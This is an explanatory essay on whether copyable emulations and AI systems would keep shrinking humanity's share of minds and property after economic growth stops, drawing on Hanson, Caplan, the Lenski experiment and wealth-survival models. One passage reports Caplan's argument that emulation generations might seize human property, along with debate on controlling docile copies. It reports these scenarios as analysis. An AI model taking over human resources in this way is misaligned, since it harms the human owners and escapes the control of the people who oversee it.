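# Do Copyable AI Agents Keep Eroding Humanity's Share After Economic Growth Ends?

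## What can still shift once growth has stopped

Digital agents are minds or workers that run as software. They include AI systems, which are already in use, and emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains (also called uploads or ems). Anyone with the hardware and the right to do so can copy a digital agent, and the copy starts out knowing everything the original knew. A human worker, by contrast, takes about two decades to raise and train. Because of this difference, economists and philosophers have asked what would happen to humanity's place among copyable minds, and whether its share of people and property would keep shrinking even after the economy stopped growing.

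If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, as Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, then total output and income per head must eventually stop rising, and population growth may afterwards push income per head down to subsistence. Resource saturation is when all reachable matter, energy and land are in use, so total output no longer grows. Subsistence is the income that just covers what an agent needs to keep running and working, which means food and shelter for a human, or electricity and hardware for a digital agent. Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) places subsistence for an upload at the point where any further cut in its living standard would lower its productivity so much that it could no longer afford even the reduced standard.

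A lineage is an original together with all its descendants or copies. If a woman has her brain emulated and the emulation makes a million copies, her lineage grows by more than a million while the number of biological humans stays the same. The copies count toward her side if shares are measured by lineage, but toward the digital side if "humanity" means biological humans.

### Heads, holdings and power

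Suppose ten billion humans live beside 990 billion digital agents and own 60% of all land, energy and matter. Humanity's headcount share, its fraction of all minds, is 1%. Its resource share, its fraction of owned resources or of the income they yield, is 60%. A forecast that humanity "dwindles to 1%" therefore means little unless we know which share it refers to.

Hanson wrote that people who do not want many copies of themselves should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". He expected such lineages to make up a falling fraction of the population and of total wealth, but he still expected most of their members to grow richer because total wealth would be rising so fast. That depends on growth. Once the total is constant, a group that keeps losing its share of resources keeps getting poorer.

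Political power, meaning a say over law, force and public decisions, is a third quantity. If each mind has one vote, the humans in the example have 1% of the votes. If influence follows property, they have closer to 60%. Hanson thought that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification once people could copy themselves. Political power can also change who owns what, since whoever writes the tax code can move property in either direction. Hanson preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning copying, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose from their arrival. He added in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

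### How shares move when the total stands still

The arithmetic comes from evolutionary theory. Let N_i be the number of individuals of type i, and let f_i be the type's net growth rate: births or copies, minus deaths or deletions, per head per year. Write x_i for the type's share of the whole population. Differentiating N_i divided by the total gives the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f_mean)

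Here f_mean is the share-weighted average of the growth rates, which is also the growth rate of the total. A type's share rises or falls depending on whether it grows faster or slower than this average, which need not be positive. When f_mean is zero, the equation becomes dx_i/dt = x_i f_i, so types with positive growth rates still gain share from types with negative ones.

In *The stagnation paradox*, the biologist Hanna Kokko (2021) gives an example in which an ancestral type and an evolved type start with a million individuals each, in a place that can hold only two million. Later, the ancestral type has fallen to 740,740 and the evolved type has risen to 1,259,260. The total is unchanged, but the ratio of evolved to ancestral individuals has risen from 1 to 1.7.

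Over a longer run, a group that makes up 99% of a constant population would fall to half of it after about 460 years, and to 1% after about 920, if its net growth rate stayed one percentage point a year below everyone else's. This is easiest to calculate with the logarithm of the odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the group's share, because it changes linearly when the difference in growth rates is constant. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recommend the same scale for microbes competing in a flask. Here the log-odds start at ln 99, or about 4.6, and fall by 0.01 a year, reaching zero at an even split and −4.6 at a share of 1%.

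| Year | Share of the large group | Its net growth per year | Net growth of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | −0.01% | +0.99% |
| 100 | 97.3% | −0.03% | +0.97% |
| 300 | 83.1% | −0.17% | +0.83% |
| 460 | 50% | −0.50% | +0.50% |
| 700 | 8.3% | −0.92% | +0.08% |
| 920 | 1% | −0.99% | +0.01% |

The change is hard to notice for the first century. In year one the large group loses a hundredth of a percentage point, which a census could easily miss. The time to reach the halfway point is inversely proportional to the disadvantage, so it takes 4,600 years at 0.1% a year and 46 years at 10%. The same equation works for property, with f_i as the rate at which a group's holdings grow or shrink.

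The example assumes that the 1% stays at 1% for nine centuries. Fink and Manhart stress that a fitness value applies to one environment, including the competitors in it, and predicts change over a short time, not necessarily the long-term outcome. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) supports this with evidence from bacteria. It retested five mutations that biologists had considered beneficial without qualification, and found that their effect depended on how common the mutants already were. A disadvantage might fade or worsen as the losing group gets rarer, so the claim that it persists needs a separate argument.

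### Four ways for the erosion to continue

Digital agents' ability to copy themselves in moments does not by itself mean that humanity's share must go to zero, even if humans take the place of the large group. The term f_i stands for realised growth, whereas the speed of copying is only potential growth. An agent that could copy itself every minute but cannot pay to run the copy has a growth rate of zero.

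In a Malthusian equilibrium, population has grown until the typical worker earns only subsistence, so a new digital agent can start up only when an old one stops. If the human population also holds steady, humanity's share of the headcount stops changing. Kokko's two types end in a similar way. Once the ancestral type has died out, each evolved individual only replaces itself, so an observer who arrived then would measure an average fitness of 1 and see no sign of the 1.7.

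So further erosion needs a channel, and a little accounting helps to find the candidates. Let E be total output, u the fraction of it that goes on keeping digital agents running, and c the upkeep of one agent. The number of digital agents that the world can support is then uE/c, and with H humans, humanity's headcount share is

H / (H + uE/c)

This expression has no term for who owns the output. Humans could own every power station and still use most of the electricity to run digital workers.

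The first channel is population growth up to the subsistence limit. When economic growth stops, there may still be far fewer digital agents than the economy could support. If there are ten billion humans and ten billion agents at that point, and the economy can support 990 billion agents, humanity's share of the headcount falls from 50% to 1% as the agents multiply, even if humans lose no property. This happens only once, but it could be quick because it takes fewer than seven doublings. Estimating how far wages would fall, and how much of the gain would go to owners as rent (income from a resource in fixed supply), requires a model of wages and rents.

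Cheaper minds are the second channel. If c halves, the same output supports 1,980 billion digital agents instead of 990 billion, which cuts humanity's headcount share to about 0.5%. The cost may be able to fall much further. Hanson sketched an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall and a brain running about 260 times faster than a human's, on some 16 watts. If power use is proportional to speed, the same 16 watts would run 260 such minds at a human pace, so headcount also depends on whether owners prefer one fast mind or many slow ones. A better design is a gain in efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that output has stopped growing. Such gains belong to the last stretch of technical progress and end when no cheaper design remains to be found, but owners could still slow minds down to run more of them, since that needs no new technology.

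The first two channels don't change what humans own, but in the third, human-held resources pass to digital lineages through sale, debt, gift, tax, fraud or force. Peaceful transfers alone could be enough to erode humanity's share. Suppose human owners spend slightly more than their rents and sell a little land each year to cover the gap, while digital owners save and buy it. If the two groups' holdings grow at rates one percentage point apart, the table above applies to land as it did to population. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, humans could save as hard as their competitors, because whatever one group can do to gain long-run influence, another of similar size can do as well. Of the four channels, this is the most serious for human welfare, since after saturation every transfer leaves humans with less in absolute terms.

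The last channel is a changing mix among the digital lineages themselves. Some can replace others without changing their total number or humanity's share of the headcount. If lineages that respect human property give way to lineages that do not, the third channel opens. Hanson expected roughly this sort of selection. He argued that lineages too reluctant to copy would lose both wealth and numbers, and that lineages that copied for its own sake would grow for a while and then lose both as well. The winners would be those that earned the highest long-term return on all their investments, including copies.

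Assadi gives a reason why such selection might have a stronger effect after growth ends. Rapid technological change keeps altering which practices and institutions succeed, so none has time to become dominant. When technological change slows or stops, the same practices keep succeeding for long enough to spread.

### Thirty-eight years on the same ration of sugar

Biologists have observed the fourth channel under nearly constant conditions. On 24 February 1988, as Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* recounts, Richard Lenski filled 12 flasks with glucose medium and started a population of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in each. Every day since, apart from pauses for laboratory moves and the pandemic, researchers have transferred 1% of each population to a fresh flask. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations, then run out of glucose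 and stop growing until the next transfer. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes samples, which researchers can thaw to compete against their descendants. The populations had reached 82,500 generations by November 2025, according to the website of The Long-Term Evolution Experiment.

To measure fitness, researchers mix an evolved population with a reference strain, let the two compete for the same glucose, and count the colonies of each on a plate where one grows red and the other white. Relative fitness is the ratio of their growth rates. According to the curve that best fits the first 50,000 generations, the evolved bacteria grow about 1.7 times as fast as their 1988 ancestor when the two share a flask.

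Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested whether the gains were levelling off. They ran more than 1,100 competitions on nine of the populations, using samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. A model with a ceiling on fitness, fitted to the earlier data, predicted a further gain of 1.3% over those 20,000 generations. A power law, under which gains keep slowing but never stop, predicted 3.9%. The bacteria gained 5.1%, and all nine populations improved in both intervals.

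In the latest analysis, from November 2026, Fink and Manhart recalculated fitness in two ways from the competitions over the first 50,000 generations. The power law fitted slightly better than the model with a ceiling both ways, accounting for 70% of the variation against 68% on the standard measure. The difference is small, so the power law's successful forecast of later gains is stronger evidence for it than the fit. Fitness at the most recent generations is still unresolved. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*, which announced that milestone in 2024, left the question of which population was fittest to future experiments.

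Replacement can be fast. At generation 80,000 the laboratory's manager, Alexa Morton, plated one of the populations and got a single red colony among a hundred or so white ones. At 80,500 the colours were about equal. At 80,767, less than four months of transfers after the first plate, she counted 54 red colonies and no white ones. The glucose ration was the same throughout. Sequencing at the midpoint suggested that the red colonies came from a new variant within the flask, not from contamination. Colour makes no difference to survival there, so the red lineage must have had some other advantage. Going from 1% to half in 500 generations implies an advantage of roughly 0.9% per generation, close to the rate in the worked example, although the starting figure is uncertain because it rests on one colony.

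However, selection does not always leave only one lineage. Michigan State University reports that two distinct lineages have coexisted in one flask for tens of thousands of generations, even though biologists had expected a single winner in such a simple environment. Selection also does not always favour greater numbers. Kokko notes that evolved populations, grown on their own, yield fewer but larger cells than the ancestor did.

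The flask is an imperfect model of a saturated economy. Its population returns to the same size each day, but only after a new burst of growth following each transfer. More importantly, bacteria own nothing. Glucose goes to whichever cell absorbs it first, and no cell can set some aside for its descendants or lease it to a faster-growing rival. A type that falls behind in numbers therefore also loses its share of the food, whereas a human landowner who has no children still keeps the land for as long as the law protects ownership.

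The experiment also doesn't test the effect of foresight. Its new types arise by blind mutation, and the old types can't respond to them. But an owner who saw that a rival lineage had reached a 1% share could save more, change the terms of a lease or lobby for a limit on copying.

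## The Malthusian forecast: copies multiply until wages reach subsistence

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Industrial economies have avoided this for about two centuries because their output has grown faster than their population. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks copying would bring back near-subsistence wages. In 1994 he expected economic growth to overtake even the fastest rate at which humans can have babies, after which wealth per person would have to keep rising for a while. But emulations of human brains would not be limited by the human birth rate. Their numbers could grow as fast as factories could build new brains and bodies, if someone paid for them.

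### One willing lawyer

Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. She is neutral about having more people like herself around, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her favourite painting, while the copy would have her skills but otherwise start from scratch. Hanson supposes she would agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any starting wealth, would cover some minimum standard of living.

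The copy can even borrow the money for its own hardware. Suppose the hardware costs $20,000, electricity and other running costs come to $3,000 a year, and contract lawyers earn $60,000 a year. If the copy spent only on running costs, it could repay the loan in about four months. If lawyers' pay fell to $8,000, repayment would take four years before interest, and no lender would agree if the hardware wore out after three. With hardware that lasts three years, the wage has to be close to $10,000 for a new copy to be worth funding.

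In an ordinary profession, a person who will work for very little has almost no effect on wages, because she can fill only one job. Copying removes that limit. Even if 999 out of 1,000 emulated lawyers refuse to make copies at the going rate, copies of the one who agrees take the work, and wages drop to near the lowest she will accept. Hanson concluded that a large fraction of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. There would be more lawyers than ever, but many of the original ones would be out of work.

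Professions in which no emulation is trained would follow more slowly, though a lender could pay for one emulation to learn the trade and recover the cost from all its copies. Hanson acknowledged that most jobs have to be learned by working beside people who already do them, and that early emulations would lack ordinary bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. He added that many near-identical minds might do badly at work that needs a variety of ideas.

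The argument assumes, as Hanson said, that nobody forcibly prevents the copying and that there are too many willing copiers for them to conspire to keep their wages high. He repeated the second condition in 2016, in a passage on "Malthusian" wages that the economist Bryan Caplan reprinted on Econlib. The same passage implies that, because the best lawyer would be as easy to copy as the worst janitor, most of the extra pay for talent would disappear and employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

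### Where the copying stops

Wages could stop falling above subsistence because almost no capable emulation thinks a copy is worth making for so little pay. Hanson called this a values limit. At a subsistence limit, many emulations may be willing to copy themselves, but a copy living on less would produce too little to support itself.

Hanson accepted that, with the values people hold today, wages would stop falling before they reached subsistence, because few productive people would agree to work for so little. His argument that wages would fall all the way depends on values changing. As wages drop, emulations that find life at the new wage unacceptable stop copying themselves, while the others continue. Copies share the original's outlook far more reliably than children share their parents', so the population soon consists mostly of descendants of the few people who were most willing to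 live on little. Lenders speed this up, because capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values" are the most likely to repay.

The same process would change attitudes to death. Many people would refuse to create a copy that would probably run out of money and have to leave its hardware, even if it might make a fortune. Others might regard losing the copy as little worse than forgetting a drunken party, because only the memories since the last copying would disappear. Hanson expected this more relaxed attitude to spread.

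Hanson had no population of copyable workers to study, so he deduced this forecast from evolutionary theory. Its most obvious difficulty is that people in many rich countries have few children, which he attributed to values that haven't yet adapted to a recent change in conditions.

The forecast also allows emulations to live somewhat above the poorest possible level, since Hanson expected the lineages with the highest long-term return to win, and those may need some leisure. A lineage can miss that return by copying too much or too little. Suppose land returns 5% a year. A lineage that loves having copies might pay for ones that return only 2%. It will have more members than its rivals for a time but less money, and eventually its rivals will be able to afford more copies. A lineage that is reluctant to copy itself makes the opposite mistake when it turns down copies that would have returned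 10%.

But reluctance to make copies is costly only while copies are an unusually good investment. Once wages have fallen to subsistence, counting the cost of hardware and borrowing, a new copy earns no more than any other asset. A family that owns land then loses nothing by making no copies. It will be a tiny part of the population, but its share of wealth need not fall any further for this reason. Hanson warned people who don't want many copies of themselves to expect a shrinking share of total wealth. The argument about copying supports that warning during the transition, but much less afterward.

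In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and utilities once firms have scanned 1,000 humans who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful ways to tweak their minds. Most wages would go to the copies of about 1,000 people. The typical emulation would work most of the time, live mainly in virtual reality and not suffer hunger or physical pain.

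In that book the economy doubles every month, and the whole era lasts only a year or two of calendar time. Low wages and very fast growth can go together because factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines, and the number of workers rises much faster than wages fall. Hanson's forecast therefore doesn't depend on growth ending, and we need more than his forecast to work out where wages and shares would settle when growth ends.

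### Wages and rents with a fixed stock of resources

Let R be the stock of resources in fixed supply, such as land and energy, and let L be the number of workers. A simple formula for total output Y is

Y = R^a L^(1−a)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. Doubling both R and L doubles output. Doubling L alone raises output by less than that, since every worker now has half as much land and energy to work with.

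In a competitive labour market, the wage w equals the amount that one more worker adds to output. Differentiating Y with respect to L gives

w = (1 − a)(R/L)^a

so the wage falls as the number of workers rises. While w is above the upkeep of one agent, s, another copy more than pays for itself. Copying stops when the two are equal, and solving for L gives the number of workers in Malthusian equilibrium:

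L = R((1 − a)/s)^(1/a)

Wages are a fraction 1 − a of output at any population size, and the owners of R receive the remaining fraction a as rent.

Let a = 0.5 and R = 1, and suppose ten humans own all of R. They work for themselves until someone makes copies, then stop working and live on rent.

| | Copies | Output | Spent on upkeep | Rent to humans | Humans' share of heads | Humans' share of output |
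|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans work, no copies | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.6 (plus 1.6 in wages) | 100% | 100% |
| Upkeep 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 9% | 50% |
| Upkeep 0.005 | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.1% | 50% |

When upkeep falls to a tenth, the number of copies rises a hundredfold. Humans, who own all the resources throughout, drop from 9% of the population to 0.1% but still receive half of output, which is now ten times larger. Each human's income, which had risen from 0.32 at the start to 0.5 before upkeep fell, rises to 5.

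The fall from 0.05 to 0.005 is a gain in efficiency, so like any such gain it has to happen before growth ends. After that, the number of copies and output stay constant, and nothing in the equations reduces humanity's share of anything.

A human who owns no land, by contrast, could earn 0.16 at the start, but the wage falls to 0.05 and then to 0.005. If it takes 0.1 to feed a human, the first drop already makes it impossible to live on wages. Hanson advised people in 1994 to diversify away from their own ability to work by investing in mutual funds and real estate, and to save more if they couldn't diversify. He thought most people who never became emulations could still gain if they held shares in the firms that lend to emulations and if enough of the copies' wages went to repaying the loans.

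The headcount is very sensitive to how close wages get to subsistence. If wages stopped at Hanson's margin of four times the upkeep of 0.05, there would be about six copies instead of 100, and humans would be 62% of the population instead of 9%. Wages "near subsistence" are therefore compatible with anything from a human majority to a small human minority, and a values limit that looks like a minor qualification to the wage forecast would greatly change the headcount.

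Wages also fall further when more of output depends on the fixed resource. With a = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in workers cuts the wage to about a thirtieth. With a = 0.1, the same increase only halves it. If nothing important is in fixed supply, wages need not fall. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) compares robots that can do every job to a bigger human population. If equipment, factories and everything else grow in proportion, each worker is as productive as before. Electricity itself could also become very valuable, a possibility missing from the usual argument that nobody will hire a human when a robot does the same work for a few cents of electricity. Wages fall reliably only if robots are close substitutes for people and total output has diminishing returns, so that extra workers make each other less productive.

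Philip Trammell thinks the crowding is weak at present because natural resources take a fairly small share of income. In a more general analysis, Trammell and Korinek find that full automation could raise or lower wages, depending partly on how important natural resources are. Both points are good reasons to doubt a confident forecast that wages will fall in the next few decades, but they are much weaker reasons after resource saturation, when land, energy and matter are by definition all in use and any new worker has to share them with existing ones.

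The table's fixed half of output is also an assumption, which follows from the Cobb-Douglas formula and would differ under another formula. Hanson expects wages' share of world income to rise. Makers of machinery might lose the matching share, as cheap workers replace equipment. If landowners lost it instead, humans would receive a smaller part of output even if they sold no land.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects human wealth to become a small fraction of the total, even as it grows rapidly. His explanation, which Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions* on his blog Bet On It, is that humans would choose worse investments than emulations and would spend more of the income from them. Neither habit appears in the model, where the owners never sell. Hanson's claim is about how property changes hands, and its truth doesn't depend on what happens to wages.

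### Would employers copy the docile?

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, has been the forecast's most persistent critic among economists. His main objection, which he raised on Econlib, is that employers who could emulate anyone would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who are content to serve and have little life outside their jobs. The resulting workforce would have no politics or property of its own, and most of Hanson's detailed picture of emulation society would be wrong.

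Caplan (2016) later set out the reasoning. Most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either. Humans would initially control which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, so they could enslave the copies. The usual economic case against slavery is that owners don't know how much a slave can do, and so punish people for failing at impossible tasks. With emulations, an owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and hold all later copies to that standard. Generations of selection for docility would also leave little risk of revolt, as with farm animals.

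Hanson answered that docile people are not the most productive. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he took the few hundred most productive people in the world as the best guide to what emulations would be like, and pointed out that threats of pain do not motivate them. Such threats seem to work only for routine physical labour. He had replied similarly to the blogger Scott Alexander, who expected employers to drug emulations until they could think only of the task at hand. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson argued that breaks make people more productive, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships.

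Caplan replied in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, on Bet On It, that this research is about workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists were not free to quit, yet they built a bomb quickly under threat of death. Hanson also had a practical objection to the first step, noting in *Caplan Debate Status* that the earliest scans would destroy the brain. The first people scanned must therefore either expect decent treatment for their copies or die against their will.

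Neither side has very good evidence. One weapons programme is weak evidence about a whole economy, and research on free employees can't establish how well captive ones would work. Peter McCluskey, a commenter on Caplan's post, raised what may be the harder problem for Caplan. An emulation running about a thousand times faster than a human would live through about three years between daily inspections. A human owner would have to leave supervision to fast emulated managers, who might sympathise with their workers.

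The dispute matters very little for humanity's share of the population. In the model above, if the ten humans own the copies as well as the land and want as much output as possible after paying for upkeep, they will add copies until the last one produces only enough to cover its own upkeep. At an upkeep of 0.05, that again gives 100 copies, whether they are free workers, debtors or slaves. Hanson made the same point when he wrote that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, and that many legal regimes would lead to similar results.

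Docility does affect property. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan answered the forecast of declining human wealth by arguing that humans would own 100% of wealth however badly they invested, because they would own the emulations and the emulations would own nothing. Human incompetence could move wealth from one human to another, but not to slaves. Half of output would still go to running the copies, but this is compatible with Caplan's 100% because his figure describes who owns wealth, while the table's 50% describes how output is used.

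Caplan also objected to the word "marginalized", which Hanson had used in 1994 ("a rich but marginalized lineage") and repeated in the book. Caplan wrote on Econlib that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalized if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, even if none of them ever ran a company. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that audiences had complained about humans no longer being at the centre of the action, and that he had borrowed their language. He agreed that humans could, for a while, own most of the new economy and decide how its spare resources were spent.

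In his most worrying argument, Caplan reasoned on Econlib that emulations would live through millennia in one calendar year and that, if they have human-like personalities, each of their generations might decide to seize human property. A 0.5% risk per generation adds up to about 40% over a hundred generations. Hanson had suggested that emulations would spare humans as people now spare retirees, since robbing them would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on. Replying to Caplan on Overcoming Bias, he said he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. This does not answer Caplan's calculation. But the calculation assumes that the risk in each generation is independent, and a legal order that has survived fifty generations might well be safer than a new one. Caplan himself thought the danger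 would not arise, because he expected emulations to be docile.

They disagreed most sharply about speed. Caplan put the odds of the world economy doubling every month at one in a million, even if emulations exist, citing zoning, scarce materials and hundreds of other bottlenecks. This disagreement hardly matters for the long-run division of population and property, since slower growth delays the equilibrium without changing it.

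Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged them 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 claims and attributed half of them to one issue, docility. The two men nearly agreed on the central forecast. Caplan reported in *What the Future Holds*, on Bet On It, that they both expected humans to consume far more than subsistence while machines that vastly outnumber them earn only enough to subsist.

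### AI systems with owners

Hanson's scenario assumes that emulations would come before human-level AI. But companies already sell the work of AI systems, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. AI systems generally have owners, and we need not suppose that they want descendants.

Much of the argument still holds after this change. When Hanson announced a growth model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* in 1998, he said it covered "uploads or AIs". In the model, machines at first do only the few jobs at which they have the greatest advantage, and human wages rise because the machines make other work more productive. Later, machines take over most jobs, and wages can then fall as fast as the price of computers. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he derived the fall in wages from two properties that any sufficiently capable robot would have. Factories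 can make it quickly, and it gains a trained robot's skills as soon as someone copies the software. He added that most of his predictions hold whether copies begin as slaves or as borrowers.

Unlike the lawyer, an AI system doesn't have to think a copy's life worth living, because its owner decides how many copies to run. Instead of the loan in the lawyer's case, the owner's company borrows against expected sales to buy chips. Copying can still stop at a values limit, but that limit now depends on the values of owners, customers and legislators. If the ten humans in the model decided to keep half their land as forest, the number of copies would fall from 100 to 50, whatever the AI systems preferred.

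Owners may also have a commercial reason to stop copying early. Hanson noted in 1994 that trained emulations would be like software, which sells for well above the cost of an extra copy so that the maker can recover its investment. If one company controlled every copy in the model and owned no land, with upkeep at 0.05, it would make the most profit by running 25 copies and charging 0.1 for the work of each, twice its upkeep. Humans would then make up 29% of the population instead of 9%. Rival developers with equally good systems would push the price back towards upkeep, so Hanson's condition that the sellers of labour compete matters as much for AI systems as it did for lawyers.

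His account of changing values applies least well to AI systems. An emulation that earns more than its upkeep can save, buy land and leave a fortune to its copies, which is how careful lineages outgrow shy and reckless ones. An AI system that belongs to a company has no savings. The profits go to shareholders, and the company gains or loses depending on how many copies it runs. As long as that remains true and the shareholders are human, AI systems could become 99.9% of all minds without acquiring any property.

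The outlook for human wages may be worse with AI systems than with emulations. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a Cobb-Douglas function with labour, equipment and a fixed amount of land. He expects better technology to maintain or perhaps even raise wages for many years, but not forever, because even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation runs out, adding workers to the same land lowers wages.

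In an economy of humans alone, starvation would eventually stop wages from falling by reducing the number of workers. With AI systems, wages can fall to the cost of running a machine. Barnett expects this to be lower than the cost of keeping a human alive, since a machine that never tires gets more done with the same energy. Land that could grow food would also be worth more as a site for computers, making food more expensive. Humans would still have a comparative advantage in the tasks where their disadvantage relative to machines is smallest. They would therefore gain something from trade, but their wages might still not buy enough food. Barnett guesses that there is a one-in-three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

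He says this is about wages, not welfare, because people could live on dividends, state benefits or charity. How many could do so depends on how widely humans hold the resources. In the table, ten people share a rent of 50. If one of them owned everything, the human share of output would still be 50%, and the other nine could each earn 0.005.

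## The case that owners who do not copy keep their share

In the model with ten human landowners, the number of copies rose from 100 to 10,000 and the humans kept all the land. According to the case for property, they could keep it forever, because a copy at subsistence spends everything it earns on electricity and hardware. Even a trillion such copies would have no money left for land.

A lineage also doesn't gain property by splitting what it already has. If an emulation who owns 1,000 acres makes 999 copies and divides the land equally, each member has one acre and the lineage still has 1,000. A human neighbour who started with 1,000 acres and made no copies still owns as much as the whole lineage.

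This works only if parents pay for their own copies. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises the alternative, in which every new mind receives something from a common pool and the population probably grows until resources run short. If parents had to pay, the population could still grow as long as a copy's wages covered its upkeep, as with Hanson's lawyer, but newcomers wouldn't dilute other people's property.

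A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, the next guide in the series, proposed writing this into law. Each lineage would count as one citizen, with one vote and one basic income, however many members it had. Another commenter expected most minds to end up in crowded lineages and a few uncrowded lineages to stay extremely rich.

### Who would sell, and who could buy?

After resource saturation, one group can add to its holdings only if another group gives something up. Suppose resources yield 2% a year, so that land worth $1 million brings in $20,000 of rent. Human owners who spend 2.1% of their wealth each year must sell 0.1% of their land to cover the gap. After t years they hold

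W(t) = W(0) e^(−0.001t)

and their share has halved after ln 2/0.001, or about 690 years, with no growth anywhere.

| Spending per year, as a share of wealth | Land sold per year | Years until half is gone | Left after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00% | none | never | 100% |
| 2.01% | 0.01% | 6,900 | 90% |
| 2.10% | 0.1% | 690 | 37% |
| 2.50% | 0.5% | 140 | 0.7% |
| 3.00% | 1% | 69 | 0.005% |

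Every sale needs a buyer who spends less than their income. If all digital agents live at subsistence and own nothing, humans who overspend can sell only to other humans, so humanity's resource share stays at 100%. If nearly all owners want to sell at once, the price of land falls until someone finds it worth saving for.

So the defence from property depends on whether any digital lineage has money to spare. A lineage could have some if it is skilled and limits its own copying. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some families of copies would decide centrally how many copies to make, so that no member could make more and undercut the rest. In the earlier example of a single seller, 25 copies earned 0.1 each and needed 0.05 each for upkeep. If those copies owned themselves, together they would have 1.25 left over each year, half the landowners' rent of 2.5. At a yield of 2%, all the land would be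 worth 125, so the family could buy 1% of it every year. A family with equally skilled rivals could not do this for long.

Emulations could also own assets because they became wealthy early. A billionaire who becomes an emulation may keep their fortune. Even Hanson's lawyer, once she had repaid the loan for her hardware, could buy a good deal of land before wages fell, and she would still own it when they reached subsistence.

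A thrifty buyer can also tempt owners to sell by bidding up the price. Suppose land that brings in $20,000 a year goes from $1 million to $2 million. An owner who spends 2% of her wealth each year now spends $40,000, twice her rent, so she has to sell some land every year. An owner who spends only her rent never has to sell, however high the price goes.

Debt can transfer the income from land to a lender without a sale. Suppose an owner has $1 million of land that earns $20,000 a year in rent, but she spends $21,000. She borrows the missing $1,000 each year at 2% and adds the interest to the loan. After about 154 years she owes $1 million, and from then on the interest takes all her rent. Unlike the owners in the table, she never cut her spending as her net wealth shrank, so selling land would have ruined her just as fast. But because she borrowed instead, she still has the title deed, and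 a land register would show no change.

### Becker's most patient household

The economist Robert Becker showed in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) that even small differences in patience can leave the most patient household owning all the capital, while every other household lives on its wages.

In the model, households live forever, or act as dynasties that care about their heirs as much as themselves. They foresee wages and returns perfectly. Each household multiplies next year's satisfaction by a fixed discount factor δ, which is below 1 and higher for more patient households. Households cannot borrow against future wages, and capital has diminishing returns.

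A household that gives up a dollar's worth of spending today gets 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the return on capital. If its spending is steady, it values that future money at δ(1 + r) of today's dollars. When this is more than 1 it saves more, and when it is less than 1 it spends more now. It can therefore hold a steady amount of property only if

δ(1 + r) = 1

All households face the same r, so if their discount factors differ, the equation can hold for only one of them. If r were high enough to keep an impatient household from running down its capital, the most patient household would keep saving, and the extra capital would push r down. r stops falling when the equation holds for the most patient household, and at that return all the others choose to spend their capital until it is gone. This happens even if one household's yearly impatience is 2% and another's is 2.1%. A narrower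 gap only slows the process.

Easier credit makes the outcome more unequal. In *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, Becker, Borissov and Dubey (2015) let households borrow against a set number of years of future wages. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and holds everyone else's debt. The more years of wages the other households can borrow against, the less they end up consuming. But the economy may not reach this steady state, and in one example it cycles forever between two levels of capital.

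Capital in these models is manufactured, unlike land. The model of Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, is closer to a saturated economy because its traders exchange goods whose total supply has an upper limit. Each trader has a survival index, equal to the logarithm of the trader's discount factor, minus a measure of how far the trader's forecasts are from the true probabilities. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing. The proof uses the upper limit on supply. The result still holds if supply grows slowly enough but may fail if it grows too quickly, so this kind of selection is more dependable once growth ends.

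The index also accounts for inaccurate beliefs. Someone who believes that a fair coin lands heads 52.2% of the time, and bets on it once a year, loses share about as fast as someone whose yearly impatience is 0.1 percentage points higher. If digital agents forecast better than humans, humans who trade on their own forecasts will lose their property even if they are equally patient. Taste for risk does not affect who survives. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), by the same two economists, likewise finds that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives, provided that markets let people trade every risk.

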